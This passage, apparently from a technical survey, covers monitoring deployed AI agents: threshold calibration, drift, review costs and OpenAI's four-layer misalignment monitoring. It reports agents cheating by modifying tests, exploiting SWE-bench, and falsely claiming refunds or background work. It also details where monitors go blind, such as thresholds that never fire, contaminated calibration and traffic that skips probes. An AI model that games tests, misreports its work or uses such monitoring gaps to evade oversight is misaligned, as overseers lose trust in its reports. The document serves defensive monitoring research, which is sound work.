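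Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. When the researchers ranked actions by their density within the target group alone, the first confirmed case came at position 62 on ImpossibleBench, position 1 on Commit0 and position 4 on SWE-bench. The tool can therefore still be useful without a second group, but much less reliably.

A list can reach one case of misbehaviour quickly and still consist mostly of other actions. The paper counts confirmed cases among the first 20 actions instead of reporting precision. The averages were 5.6 on Commit0, 1.3 on SWE-bench and 1.2 on ImpossibleBench, so on average at least 14 of the 20 did not match the answer key. Some of those may have been misbehaviour that the strict rules left out. The list also favours variety over more examples of the same problem.

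In the case studies, the researchers needed less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions for each discovery. Processing the 11,855 SWE-bench actions cost about $35. At that price, processing every action in the imagined service would cost about $5,900 a day if each run had 20 actions, so an operator might process only a sample.

Misbehaviour was far more common in these tests than failures are in the imagined service. A reviewer reading that service's runs in random order would have to read about 9,100, on average, to reach the first of the ten failures. If a 23-fold reduction carried over, the reviewer would have to read about 400. But Zhong and colleagues warn that misbehaviour found in very few runs may not form a visible cluster, so the reduction could be much smaller.

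The choice of groups also affects which failures a comparison can reveal. An operator could compare runs from before and after a model update, which would help to reveal that the new version promises refunds without issuing them, but not if the old version did the same.

### Adding discoveries to a judge's prompt

After a reviewer finds a failure, describing it to an LLM judge can improve the judge or make it worse. Zhong and colleagues chose six examples of cheating from Hodoscope's clusters and added them, with short explanations, to the prompt of judges looking for cheating on ImpossibleBench. The original prompt already said that modifying tests was never acceptable. The table shows the results before and after the change.

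| Judge | AUROC | Sensitivity at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 → 0.684 | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 → 0.712 | 36.3% → 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 → 0.907 | 70.6% → 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967 → 0.926 | 86.0% → 58.0% |

GPT-4o-mini's AUROC rose the most, by 6.5 points, but it still caught nothing at a 5% false alarm rate. GPT-4.1 improved on both measures. GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest judge, lost 28 points of sensitivity. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have made it focus on particular patterns at the expense of its broader reasoning.

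The researchers did not vary the number or choice of examples, so other examples might have worked better. Still, the results are a reason to retest a judge on both ordinary runs and known failures after every change to its prompt.

### Searching where users become unhappy

Another way to find unlisted failures is to look at how users react. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026), Sheahan describes a search at OpenAI through past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. The search used language models to identify conversations in which the user's mood worsened, assess whether something the assistant did might have caused the change, and group the problems found into common themes.

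Experts built the indicator, but it isn't specific to a particular failure. In one case, an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro led the assistant to write code that deleted entire rows. The mistake became apparent only when the user ran the code and complained that the data was gone. In another, the assistant promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours.

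Sheahan reports that conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The post does not give the share of conversations with violations or the precision of the search in normal use.

A doubling helps much less when failures are rare. Suppose the customer's mood worsens in 5% of the imagined service's runs, and those runs are twice as likely as the rest to contain a failure. The operator would have 5,000 runs to examine each day, and only about one would contain a failure. Most of the unhappy customers would be upset about something else, such as a cancelled flight. The judge's second step has to remove nearly all of these runs, so its false alarm rate largely determines the outcome.

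That step improved with more capable models. On a test set where problems were more common than in normal traffic, GPT-5 had a higher F1 than OpenAI's older o3 and o1. Sheahan attributes the gain to better recall, so it isn't evidence of fewer false alarms. The search can also miss a failure when a customer thanks the agent for a promised refund and discovers a week later that it never came, although the judges did find some problems that users seemed not to have noticed.

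### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison between indicators and anomaly detectors would use the same runs for both. Otherwise, differences in how often failures occur in each test set would affect precision, and the harmless runs might be harder in one set than in the other. Both monitors should also have access to the same data. If only the refund rule can check the payment system, its advantage might come from that access rather than the expert's understanding.

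The comparison should also allow both monitors the same number of alarms. If the refund rule raises 12 alarms a day, the comparison should use the anomaly detector's 12 highest-scoring runs each day, not the 1,000 it would flag at its usual threshold. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* compared monitors this way, but they were LLM judges and classifiers trained on labelled examples, so the result doesn't show how an unsupervised detector would perform.

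The test should include kinds of failure that the expert who built the indicator did not know about. One way is to let the expert study failures only up to a certain date, then count later failures of known and new kinds separately. Without that separation, the test would favour the indicator if the failures were familiar and the detector if they were new.

Finally, the comparison has to include the expert's time. If an engineer spends 20 hours writing and revising rules, a reviewer could have used those hours to read 240 alarms at five minutes each. Over a month, the anomaly detector could therefore raise about eight more alarms a day for the same total staff time. The comparison also has to include time spent choosing reference runs or adjusting the detector.

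None of these studies meets all four conditions. Naagarajan and Streif used the same runs for most of their signals, but they compared AUROC and did not test a set of indicators that an expert had refined for that agent. Zhong and colleagues measured review effort and rediscovered the SWE-bench exploit without using prior knowledge of it, but they used the hand-written rules as the answer key, so they could not also evaluate those rules as a competing method.

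*From Noise to Signal* (2026) is the closest study in its choice of methods. It compared the rules of Wazuh, a security monitoring system, with OpenSearch's anomaly detector and three language models under one evaluation framework. It used security logs, not records of AI agents. Its measures include the false alarm rate, F1 and the language models' response times, but they do not compare the methods at the same number of alarms or account for the work of writing the rules.

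## Setting the alarm threshold without labelled failures

An operator without labelled failures has to set the alarm threshold using good runs, meaning runs without failure. The simplest method, used with the Mahalanobis detector, is to set the threshold at a high quantile of the scores on a calibration set of runs believed to be good. If 1% of those runs score above the threshold, about 1% of future good runs should too, as long as they resemble the calibration runs. If the monitor scores every step, the operator uses each run's highest score.

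This method controls the false alarm rate, which depends only on the scores of good runs, but it can't determine sensitivity because the calibration set doesn't show how failures score. Suppose a threshold flags 0.1% of good runs in the imagined service, or 100 a day. If failures get extreme scores, the monitor might catch nine of the ten, with a precision of 8.3%. If failures score just like good runs, it catches one in a thousand, with a precision of 0.01%, which is no better than picking runs at random. The operator gets about 109 alarms a day in the first case and 100 in the second, and has to review them to tell which case applies.

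### Conformal risk control

The share of calibration runs above a threshold is only an estimate, and with a small calibration set it can be too low by luck. Conformal risk control corrects for this. Schirmer and colleagues apply it to a score that estimates the probability that a run is going well, so a low score is a bad sign. Their monitor raises an alarm at the first step where the score falls below the threshold, and it uses the same threshold at every step. With n good calibration runs, a threshold is acceptable if

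n/(n + 1) × observed false alarm rate + 1/(n + 1) ≤ target

A threshold that flags k of the n good runs is acceptable if (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most the target false alarm rate. The operator chooses the acceptable threshold that flags the most runs. With 500 good runs and a target of 1%, k can be at most 4, even though 5 is exactly 1% of 500.

The added 1 counts the next good run. If that run comes from the same mix as the calibration runs, it is equally likely to hold any rank among all n + 1 runs. A threshold that flags k calibration runs will flag the new run only if it ranks among the k + 1 most extreme, so the chance of a false alarm is at most (k + 1)/(n + 1) for any detector, even one that cannot detect failures.

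This guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. If a threshold flags none of 9,999 good runs, the average false alarm rate is 0.01%, or ten false alarms a day in the imagined service. But there is about a 37% chance that the actual rate for the operator's threshold is higher.

Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version, which computes an upper confidence limit for the false alarm rate at each threshold and requires that limit to be at or below the target. At 95% confidence, no more than one calibration set in 20 leads to a threshold whose true false alarm rate exceeds the target. The stricter threshold usually catches fewer failures.

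### How many good runs a target needs

With n calibration runs, even a threshold that flags none of them has to satisfy 1/(n + 1) ≤ target, which sets a minimum for n. For the stricter version, Gao requires n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − target), where δ is the accepted chance of drawing a calibration set that gives a threshold with a false alarm rate above the target. The table uses δ = 5%.

| Target false alarm rate | Good runs needed, average guarantee | Good runs needed, 95% confidence |
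|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

With fewer runs, no threshold qualifies. In one of Gao's tests, the calibration set had only 23 independent good cases, too few for even a 10% target, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao points out that this gives a false alarm rate of zero, which should not count as a success.

With the minimum of 9,999 good runs, the threshold must be at least the highest score in the set. One harmless but unusual run, such as the school party with 40 date changes, could then determine which failures the monitor can catch. With 99,999 good runs, nine can score above the threshold, so a single unusual run matters much less.

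The imagined service handles 9,999 runs in about two and a half hours, but checking that they are all good would take 833 hours at five minutes per run. The runs should also be independent. Gao counts ten attempts at the same case as one calibration unit, because repeated attempts tend to share whatever makes the case look strange.

Coarse scores can also prevent a monitor from raising any alarms. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that sorts partly finished agent runs into a limited number of risk states. With a threshold meant to allow 10% false alarms, the monitor raised no alarm on any test run in 25 of 48 experiments. Successful calibration runs had reached the highest risk state so often that raising an alarm even at that state would have exceeded the target. An earlier calculation had hidden part of the problem because a rounding error counted tied scores as above the threshold,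 which inflated both the false alarm rate and the sensitivity.

### Tests for continuous monitoring

Repeating a drift test every day adds false alarms, just as testing many features does. An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how long monitoring lasts or how often someone checks the result.

Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, explain such tests as a series of bets. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each new observation. As long as everything is normal, the bets are fair, so the money should not grow, and the chance of it ever reaching 1/α is at most α. To limit the chance of a false alarm to 1%, the monitor raises an alarm when it has 100 units.

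Suppose 1% of the imagined service's runs normally score above some cut-off. A fair bet could double the money when a run scores above the cut-off and multiply it by about 0.99 otherwise. If the share of high scores rises to 2%, the money reaches 100 times its starting amount after about 1,200 runs on average, or 17 minutes of traffic.

Anytime-valid tests on the whole stream are good at detecting broad changes, but they are of little use for detecting a small increase in rare failures. A doubling from ten to twenty failures a day is as hard to detect with these tests as with a drift test. Even the best bet would need about nine million runs, or three months, and that assumes the normal share stays at exactly 1% throughout.

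The same kind of test can monitor a single run of unknown length. E-valuator (Sadhuka et al.) estimates how many times more likely a run's scores are if the run fails than if it succeeds. One version raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/α, and another sets its threshold using the highest ratios from successful calibration runs. Here α limits the false alarm rate per run, not the chance of ever raising a false alarm across all runs.

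Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions of E-valuator with their own simpler thresholds. They tested them on the Mistral solutions from their test of token probabilities, on solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% of the problems right, and on two collections of harmful conversations. All the monitors stayed within their false alarm targets except the 1/α version of E-valuator, which exceeded targets of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. Its guarantee requires the exact ratio, but the method has to estimate that ratio from data.

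On the mathematical problems, E-valuator detected more of the wrong solutions than the simpler thresholds, but much later. The simpler thresholds raised their alarms about halfway through a solution. On the conversations, E-valuator did best on one collection and the simpler thresholds did best on the other. E-valuator needs labelled failures to estimate its ratio, whereas the simpler thresholds are set to limit false alarms and need only good runs. An operator without labelled failures has to use the simpler method, which seems to perform almost as well.

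Schirmer and colleagues can also set a threshold that limits missed failures by applying the same condition to a calibration set of failures. Limiting misses to 10% takes at least nine labelled failures. Finding nine by reading randomly chosen runs from the imagined service would mean reading about 90,000.

An anytime-valid test can track the error rate itself if some human labels are available. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a limited number of human labels with another model's judgements to monitor a question-answering system. The chance of a false alarm stayed below its 15% target at every time step. When the true error rate passed the allowed level at step 280, the alarm came at about step 500. This approach suits fairly common errors, since a few hundred labelled runs from the imagined service would probably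 contain no failures.

### Failures hidden in the calibration set

An operator who can't check thousands of runs may calibrate the threshold on unchecked ones. In the hypothetical service, a day's 100,000 runs include about ten hidden failures. For a target of 0.01%, the condition allows nine flagged runs, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score. The threshold's effect depends on how many of the hidden failures are among the ten highest scores. The table assumes that the remaining failures look like ordinary runs.

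| Hidden failures among the ten highest scores | False alarms a day | Failures caught a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 10 | Almost none |
| Five | About 5 | About 5 |
| All ten | Fewer than 1 | About 9 |

Hidden failures with high scores raise the threshold, so the false alarm rate stays at or below its target. But the threshold limits the total number of alarms, both true and false, to about ten a day.

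The loss is much larger if the target false alarm rate is below the base rate of failures. At a target of 0.001%, the threshold is the highest score in the calibration set. Even if the detector ranked every failure above every good run, this threshold would catch only about one future failure in eleven. If the calibration set contained no failures, the same detector would catch nearly all future failures. At a target of 1%, ten failures among about 1,000 flagged runs make little difference to the threshold.

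*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) measured the same effect at higher levels of contamination. With all outliers removed from the calibration set, the false alarm rate was 3% and the detector caught about 41% of outliers. When 5% of the calibration data were hidden outliers, the false alarm rate fell to 1.6% and the detection rate fell to 29%.

Deleting the most suspicious calibration examples without checking them raised the false alarm rate to 5.4%, because it also removed unusual but normal data. Checking them and removing only the confirmed outliers gave a false alarm rate of 2.2% and a detection rate of about 35%. An operator of the imagined service could check the 50 highest-scoring calibration runs in about four hours. Failures with lower scores can stay in the calibration set, since they barely affect the threshold.

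### Updating the threshold after every run

A monitor can adjust its threshold continuously instead of calibrating it once. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI models that control robot arms. Each attempt at a task, or episode, ends in a known success or failure. With a target of 10%, the paper's rule raises the threshold by 0.045 after an episode with an alarm and lowers it by 0.005 after one without. These changes balance when one episode in ten causes an alarm.

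They compared two versions of the rule on nine simulated tasks. One version updated the threshold after every episode, and the other only after successful ones.

| Episodes used to update the threshold | False alarm rate | Failing episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5% | 29.4% |
| Successful only | 8.2% | 94.1% |

Updating the threshold after every episode keeps the total alarm rate, counting both true and false alarms, near 10% of episodes. The published rates imply that about a third of the episodes failed, so true alarms alone would have exceeded 10% if the monitor had caught most failures. Instead, the rule raised the threshold after correct alarms until the monitor missed most failures.

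Failures are far rarer in the imagined service, where the base rate is 0.01%. With a target of 1%, at most ten of about 1,000 daily alarms would be failures, so both versions would behave almost identically. The difference becomes important as the target approaches the base rate, and a monitor needs a target about that low to have reasonable precision.

Updating the threshold only after successes requires knowing which runs succeeded. A robot's operator can often see this, but the airline's operator mostly can't. If the operator reviews only alarms, the threshold can only rise, because every run confirmed as good is a false alarm. Lowering it requires confirmed good runs that raised no alarm, so the operator also has to review a random sample of unflagged runs and correct for reviewing flagged and unflagged runs at different rates.

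Jadhav and colleagues point to a mathematical guarantee that holds even while the detector is changing. After N confirmed good runs, the false alarm rate so far is within 21/N of the target, so the imagined service would need 210,000 such runs to get within 0.01 percentage points. They acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover how many failures the monitor detects.

### When conditions change

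The guarantee for a threshold calibrated once holds only while future good runs resemble the calibration runs. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, tested what happens after those runs change. CURA monitors an agent that uses desktop software. At each step it scores signs of trouble, such as phrases like "going in circles", heavy token use and unexpected screen changes. It keeps a running total that rises when these signs persist and falls towards zero when they stop, and raises an alarm when the total reaches the threshold.

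The agent completed 290 of 361 tasks and failed the other 71. Kumar and colleagues chose thresholds using successful runs only. Starting with the strictest threshold and moving to looser ones, they used an exact binomial test to check that each one's false alarm rate was below the target. They stopped when a threshold failed the test and used the last one that had passed.

| Target | Actual false alarm rate | Failures caught |
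|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% |

They also repeated the procedure 200 times, each time holding out some successful runs from both fitting and calibration. The false alarm rate on those runs exceeded the 10% target in 4.5% of repeats, close to the 5% the method allows, so the guarantee worked well while conditions stayed the same.

Kumar and colleagues then applied the monitor, with the same threshold, to runs in which a stronger model did the agent's planning, and the false alarm rate tripled. At a rate of 6.6%, the imagined service would have about 6,600 false alarms a day, and tripling the rate would raise that to nearly 20,000. The paper mainly describes using the stronger planner to retry tasks that had failed or raised an alarm, so harder tasks may explain part of the increase.

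Continuous updating helps with these changes, but it has limits. Jadhav and colleagues changed the lighting, the colour of objects, the camera position or the wear on the robot without giving the monitor any information about the change. Across six sets of simulated tasks, the monitor's overall false alarm rate was between 8.2% and 8.9%, close to the 10% target. The rate for an earlier monitor with a fixed threshold rule ranged from 8.2% to 23.2%.

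When the lighting and the objects changed together, however, the updating monitor's false alarm rate rose to between 19% and 37%. Between 45% and 78% of episodes failed under these conditions, so the monitor had few successes from which to update its threshold. Each set of conditions lasted 60 episodes, so a failure rate of 77% left only about 14 successes, too few for the mathematical guarantee to be meaningful.

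Failures were common in both studies, at 20% of CURA's runs and at least 12% of episodes in the simulated tasks. The false alarm rates are calculated from successful runs, so they don't depend directly on how common failures are, but neither study tests a target false alarm rate near 0.01%. A service where nearly every run is good would also be unlikely to have too few successes, and confirming which runs succeeded would be the harder problem.

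### Ways to recalibrate

The easiest option is to recalibrate on a schedule, for example every Sunday, using the past week's unchecked runs. If a software update on Monday raises the scores of good runs, the operator has six days of extra false alarms. The new calibration set will also include any failures that the update introduced. If 50 runs a day now fail in the same new way and get the highest scores, a threshold aimed at 0.01% will flag only about ten of them.

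Recalibrating straight after each update shortens the period of extra false alarms. But the service needs about two and a half hours to handle the minimum of 9,999 runs, and the customers in those hours may differ from those later in the day.

Calibrating on confirmed good runs keeps new failures from raising the threshold, but reviewers have to spend time checking them. It can also introduce a bias, because reviewers can more easily confirm that a simple date change succeeded than that a complicated refund did. If the calibration set contains mostly simple runs, the threshold will be too low for complicated ones, which will then cause more false alarms than the target allows.

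A third option is to fix the number of alarms, for example by flagging the 100 highest-scoring runs each day. This makes the workload predictable, but the number of alarms no longer shows whether anything has changed. If failures rose from 10 to 500 a day, the monitor would still raise 100 alarms and catch at most a fifth of the failures. The operator would notice the increase only because reviewers found that more of the alarms were real.

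In *The Price of Self-Calibration*, Atarmla (2026) calculates how much evidence a monitor loses when its threshold updates after every run. If a fault permanently raises all scores by d, it causes about d/η extra alarms in total, where η is the step size of the updates. With an η of 0.05, a fault that adds 0.5 to every score causes about ten extra alarms, even if it lasts for years, because the threshold rises by 0.5 and the alarm rate returns to its target.

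If the fault develops over one day, those ten extra alarms are spread among about 1,000 ordinary ones at a 1% target. The updates make the daily count much steadier than the usual random variation of about 31 alarms. For scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, Atarmla's formula gives a variation of only about three alarms, so ten extra would stand out. An operator who still expected a variation of 31 would ignore them. The operator could also plot the threshold, because every lasting rise in scores shows up there.

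Even then, a rise in the threshold doesn't show whether its cause is harmless. Suppose a monitor must tolerate harmless drift of up to 0.1 points a week in either direction. A fault that adds 0.2 points a week, combined with a harmless decline of 0.1, looks exactly like a harmless rise of 0.1. Atarmla proves that no method using only these scores can detect such a fault more often than it raises false alarms. Detecting it requires other information, such as human review of some runs.

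*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) lets an operator repeatedly change the model, the documents it searches, the score or the threshold while keeping a single overall limit on false alarms. The operator must calibrate and certify each change before using it. Every attempt at certification uses part of the total error allowance, and a smaller share requires more data. For a threshold aimed at a 0.01% false alarm rate, reducing the accepted chance of an unlucky calibration set from 5% to 0.1% raises the minimum from 29,956 good runs to about 69,000.

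Recalibration can't improve a monitor that has stopped ranking failures above good runs, because moving a threshold doesn't change the order of the scores. When Jadhav and colleagues replayed recorded runs of real robots, a monitor without updates had an AUROC of 0.62 on its original task and 0.54 after a switch to a new task or a new version of the robot's model. A new threshold could have restored its false alarm rate, but the monitor would have flagged failures only slightly more often than good runs.

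## Reviewing alarms: workload, layers and cost

A monitor with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate raises about 1,009 alarms a day in the imagined service, and nine of them are real. If a reviewer takes ten minutes to read a run and check what happened, each day's alarms take 168 hours to review, which is a full day's work for 21 people. Because the service runs at weekends too, the operator would need about 30 employees who each work five days a week.

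Each reviewer would read 48 alarms a day and find a real failure once every two or three days. The operator would pay for nearly 19 hours of review per failure found. A false alarm rate of 0.1% at the same sensitivity would cut the review time per failure to two hours.

Ten minutes per alarm is optimistic for some systems. Engineers in the FAME study took about 2.5 hours to review each false alarm on a window of mixed log lines. At that rate, reviewing 1,009 alarms a day would take more than 300 people.

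### When alarms outnumber reviewers

Suppose the operator has only five reviewers, who can together read 240 alarms a day. If they pick alarms at random, they find about two of the ten daily failures, so the whole process has a sensitivity of 21%, compared with 90% for the monitor alone. The other 769 alarms each day go unread, and after a week the backlog would take more than three weeks to clear. Reading the highest-scoring alarms first helps only if failures score higher than the other flagged runs.

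Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise 80% of real failures and wrongly confirm 2% of false alarms, a team that reads all 1,009 alarms will confirm about seven failures and 20 false alarms. Nearly three in four of the confirmed cases that reach engineers will therefore be wrong. Accuracy is a poor measure of how well the team finds failures, because someone who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99% of the time.

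People who handle too many alarms may stop paying attention to them, which is called alert fatigue. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 people in 11 countries who work on such systems. About a third answered an open question about the difficulties of monitoring. The most common theme, at 40%, was the effort and expense of running monitors, which included alert fatigue from false alarms. Setup, including the choice of alert thresholds, made up another 31%, and one participant mentioned "noisy alerts".

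The survey shows that practitioners find false alarms a burden, but it didn't measure how many alarms they received or whether fatigue made them miss real ones. The 40% figure also covers other costs, such as storage and learning new tools. Axelsson estimated that operators stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. That estimate came from other industries, but far more than half of this monitor's alarms are false.

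Grouping similar alarms can reduce the work. Suppose 300 of the day's alarms come from a new hotel-booking feature. A reviewer could read ten of them, find nothing wrong and dismiss the rest, saving 48 hours. But ten harmless runs are weak evidence about the other 290. If the reviewer chose the ten at random, up to about a quarter of the group could still be failures, at 95% confidence.

### Choosing the threshold by cost

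Whether 1,009 alarms a day are too many depends on what a missed failure costs. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, and M the cost of missing a failure, over and above the cost of reviewing it. The monitor's errors then cost an average of

p(1 − s)M + (1 − p)fF

per run. If the operator lowers the threshold a little, sensitivity rises by Δs and the false alarm rate by Δf. The change saves pΔsM in missed failures and adds (1 − p)ΔfF in false alarms, so it is worthwhile only while

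Δs / Δf > (1 − p)/p × F/M

The left side is the slope of the curve that plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate. If one run in 10,000 fails and a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm (for example, $10,000 compared with $10 of a reviewer's time), the right side is 9,999 / 1,000, or about 10.

The table applies the rule to an invented monitor with four possible thresholds. Each slope measures the gain over the row above, and the unit of cost is one false alarm.

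| False alarm rate | Sensitivity | Slope | Daily cost if M = 1,000F | Daily cost if M = 100F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | – | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 30% | 3,000 | 7,010 | 710 |
| 0.1% | 55% | 278 | 4,600 | 550 |
| 1% | 75% | 22 | 3,500 | 1,250 |
| 5% | 88% | 3 | 6,200 | 5,120 |

When a miss costs as much as 1,000 false alarms, the best false alarm rate is 1%, because the slope is 22 there and falls to 3 at the next step. Precision is then only about 0.7%, but the monitor still cuts the total cost by nearly two thirds. If a miss costs only as much as 100 false alarms, the required slope is about 100 and the best rate is 0.1%. At a rate of 1%, the operator would then lose more money than with no monitor.

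An operator without labelled failures doesn't know the monitor's sensitivity, but can still lower the threshold slightly and have reviewers count how many of the extra alarms are real. The rule amounts to requiring more than one real failure for every M/F extra false alarms (1,000 in the first cost column).

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 extra alarms is real, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 of them without finding a failure, which would take 500 hours.

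Failures also differ in cost, and an anomaly score doesn't measure the harm a run could do. An agent that loses a $5,000 refund does more damage than one that assigns the wrong seat. The operator can apply the rule separately to different kinds of run. If large-refund runs fail as often as other runs but each failure costs ten times as much, the required slope for those runs falls from about 10 to about 1, which justifies a lower threshold.

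### When acting on alarms costs more than ignoring them

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured whether acting on a monitor's alarms saved anything. They tested AI models that control a simulated robot arm using camera images and written instructions. One of their monitors tracks the time since the arm last moved more than a centimetre between checks. After an alarm, the robot stops, resets the scene and restarts the task.

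They assumed that a typical successful attempt costs a tenth as much as a reset. Acting on alarms is then worthwhile only if the false alarm rate is below

p/(1 − p) × s × (saving per failure caught / cost per false alarm)

OpenVLA-OFT failed in 13.7% of attempts, always by running out of time at step 220. The monitor caught 87.9% of those failures, on average at step 133. Stopping there saves 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 of a reset. Interrupting an attempt that would have succeeded adds the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the robot has to reset and repeat the task. The break-even false alarm rate is therefore 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.09 / 1.24, or about 1%, where 0.159 is the ratio of failures to successes.

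The researchers set the monitor's threshold on separate validation data to give a false alarm rate of 5%. The table shows the results on new attempts with OpenVLA-OFT and a second model, π0.5.

| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that failed | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Failures caught | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Actual false alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |
| Break-even rate for this monitor | 1.01% | 0.45% |
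| Break-even rate for a perfect, instant detector | 2.8–3.3% | 2.0–2.4% |

Even at its intended rate of 5%, the monitor would have raised too many false alarms. For OpenVLA-OFT, acting on its alarms raised the cost of each completed task by 0.08 resets (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.14). It still raised the cost when the researchers valued time at half or five times as much.

Common measures of detection quality were a poor guide to whether acting on alarms was cheaper than ignoring them. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested five monitors on up to four sets of attempts, using AUROC and several measures of timing. The monitors passed 61 of 75 such tests, but none of 15 cost comparisons showed a saving from acting on their alarms.

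The extra cost was 3 to 13 times lower when an alarm triggered a gentler response, a short scripted recovery in which the arm paused and pulled back before trying again. Even then, no monitor was demonstrably better than no intervention. When thresholds were chosen to minimise cost, the chosen threshold produced no alarms on new attempts in five of eight cases.

Interventions reduced costs in some tests where failures were more common. One monitor reduced them slightly on a deliberately weakened robot that failed 34% of the time. If the stronger robot failed only once in 10,000 attempts and the other quantities stayed roughly the same, the break-even false alarm rate would be below 0.001%.

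These results depend on a missed failure doing little harm. A simulated robot that fails wastes time but breaks nothing, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose the costs themselves. In the imagined service, with 90% sensitivity and a miss as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the same formula gives a break-even false alarm rate of 9%. Below that rate, the monitor is better than no monitor, though a stricter threshold may be even better.

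The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response. Wasting ten minutes of a reviewer's time is much less harmful than cancelling a customer's booking halfway through. An operator might therefore use a low threshold for sending runs to reviewers and a much higher one for stopping an agent automatically.

### Checking alarms before people see them

An operator can put an automatic checker between the detector and the reviewers. The detector scores every run, the checker checks only the runs the detector flags, and the reviewers read only the runs that both flag.

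Suppose the detector and the checker each have 90% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate, and their errors are independent. The detector flags nine failures and 1,000 harmless runs. The checker keeps about eight of those failures and ten of the harmless runs. Together they have a sensitivity of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and a false alarm rate of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. Precision rises to about 45%, and one reviewer can review the day's 18 alarms in three hours.

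The detector's and checker's errors are unlikely to be independent, however. The checker reads the harmless runs that the detector scored as most unusual, and it may flag them for the same reasons. A language model could easily flag the agent that changed 40 bookings for a school party, too. AlignmentCheck, for example, had a much higher false alarm rate on a benchmark with many difficult harmless runs. If the checker also flags 30% of the detector's false alarms, precision falls below 3%.

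| Arrangement | Sensitivity | False alarms a day | Precision | Review hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 90% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 168 |
| Detector, then independent checker | 81% | 10 | 45% | 3 |
| Detector, then checker that passes 30% of false alarms | 81% | 300 | 2.6% | 51 |
| Two independent monitors, alarm if either flags a run | 99% | 1,990 | 0.5% | 333 |

The last row shows the opposite case, in which each monitor can raise an alarm on its own. This arrangement catches more failures but roughly doubles the work.

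A checker's false alarm rate on ordinary runs doesn't predict how many of the detector's false alarms it will remove. The operator can measure that share without labels by running the checker on the detector's alarms, because about 99% of them are false. If the checker passes 308 of 1,009 alarms, it is passing about 30% of the false ones.

A checker that uses different evidence from the detector is more likely to make different mistakes. For example, a detector might flag a conversation about a refund because the wording is unusual. A checker could then look in the payment system to see whether the refund was paid, and the wording would not affect the result.

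The checker can remove false alarms but can't recover a failure that the detector missed, so it often makes sense to give the detector a low threshold. Suppose a lower threshold gives the detector 99% sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate. With an independent checker, the system catches about nine failures a day, and reviewers read about 100 false alarms. The checker now reads 10,000 runs a day, which costs $200 at two cents a run, compared with $2,000 for checking every run.

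### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system with four automated layers followed by a human response. The system checks for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the company expects, such as deception or unauthorised actions. Two news reports, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI's *OpenAI*, describe what each layer reads.

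| Layer | What it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | The model's activations | Sends flagged activity to layer 1 |
| 1: model-based reviewer | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Sends suspicious cases to layer 2 |
| 2: investigative agent | The agent's full history and the purpose of the task | Reconstructs events and can run code in an isolated environment |
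| 3: automated investigation | Network logs, other system records and past incidents | Decides whether to alert a person |

The probes use little computing power, and OpenAI tunes them to catch as many problems as possible, even if they raise false alarms. The later layers use more computing power on fewer cases. OpenAI also sends layer 1 a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. Diario TI reports that the company does this because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. In the imagined service, this sample would add nearly 5,000 runs a day to the checker's work, about five times as many as the detector's alarms.

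Two kinds of traffic skip the probes and go straight to layer 1. One is reinforcement learning of OpenAI's most advanced models, which trains them by rewarding successful attempts. The other is OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes", which could mean that they flag too much of this traffic or miss too much.

For this traffic, the layer 1 reviewer checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to save space. A turn can be long, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

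Layer 2 has separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for cases that may need immediate action, such as access to a system without permission. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers may want to study even if it poses no immediate danger. They are separate so that interesting but harmless cases don't wake someone at night.

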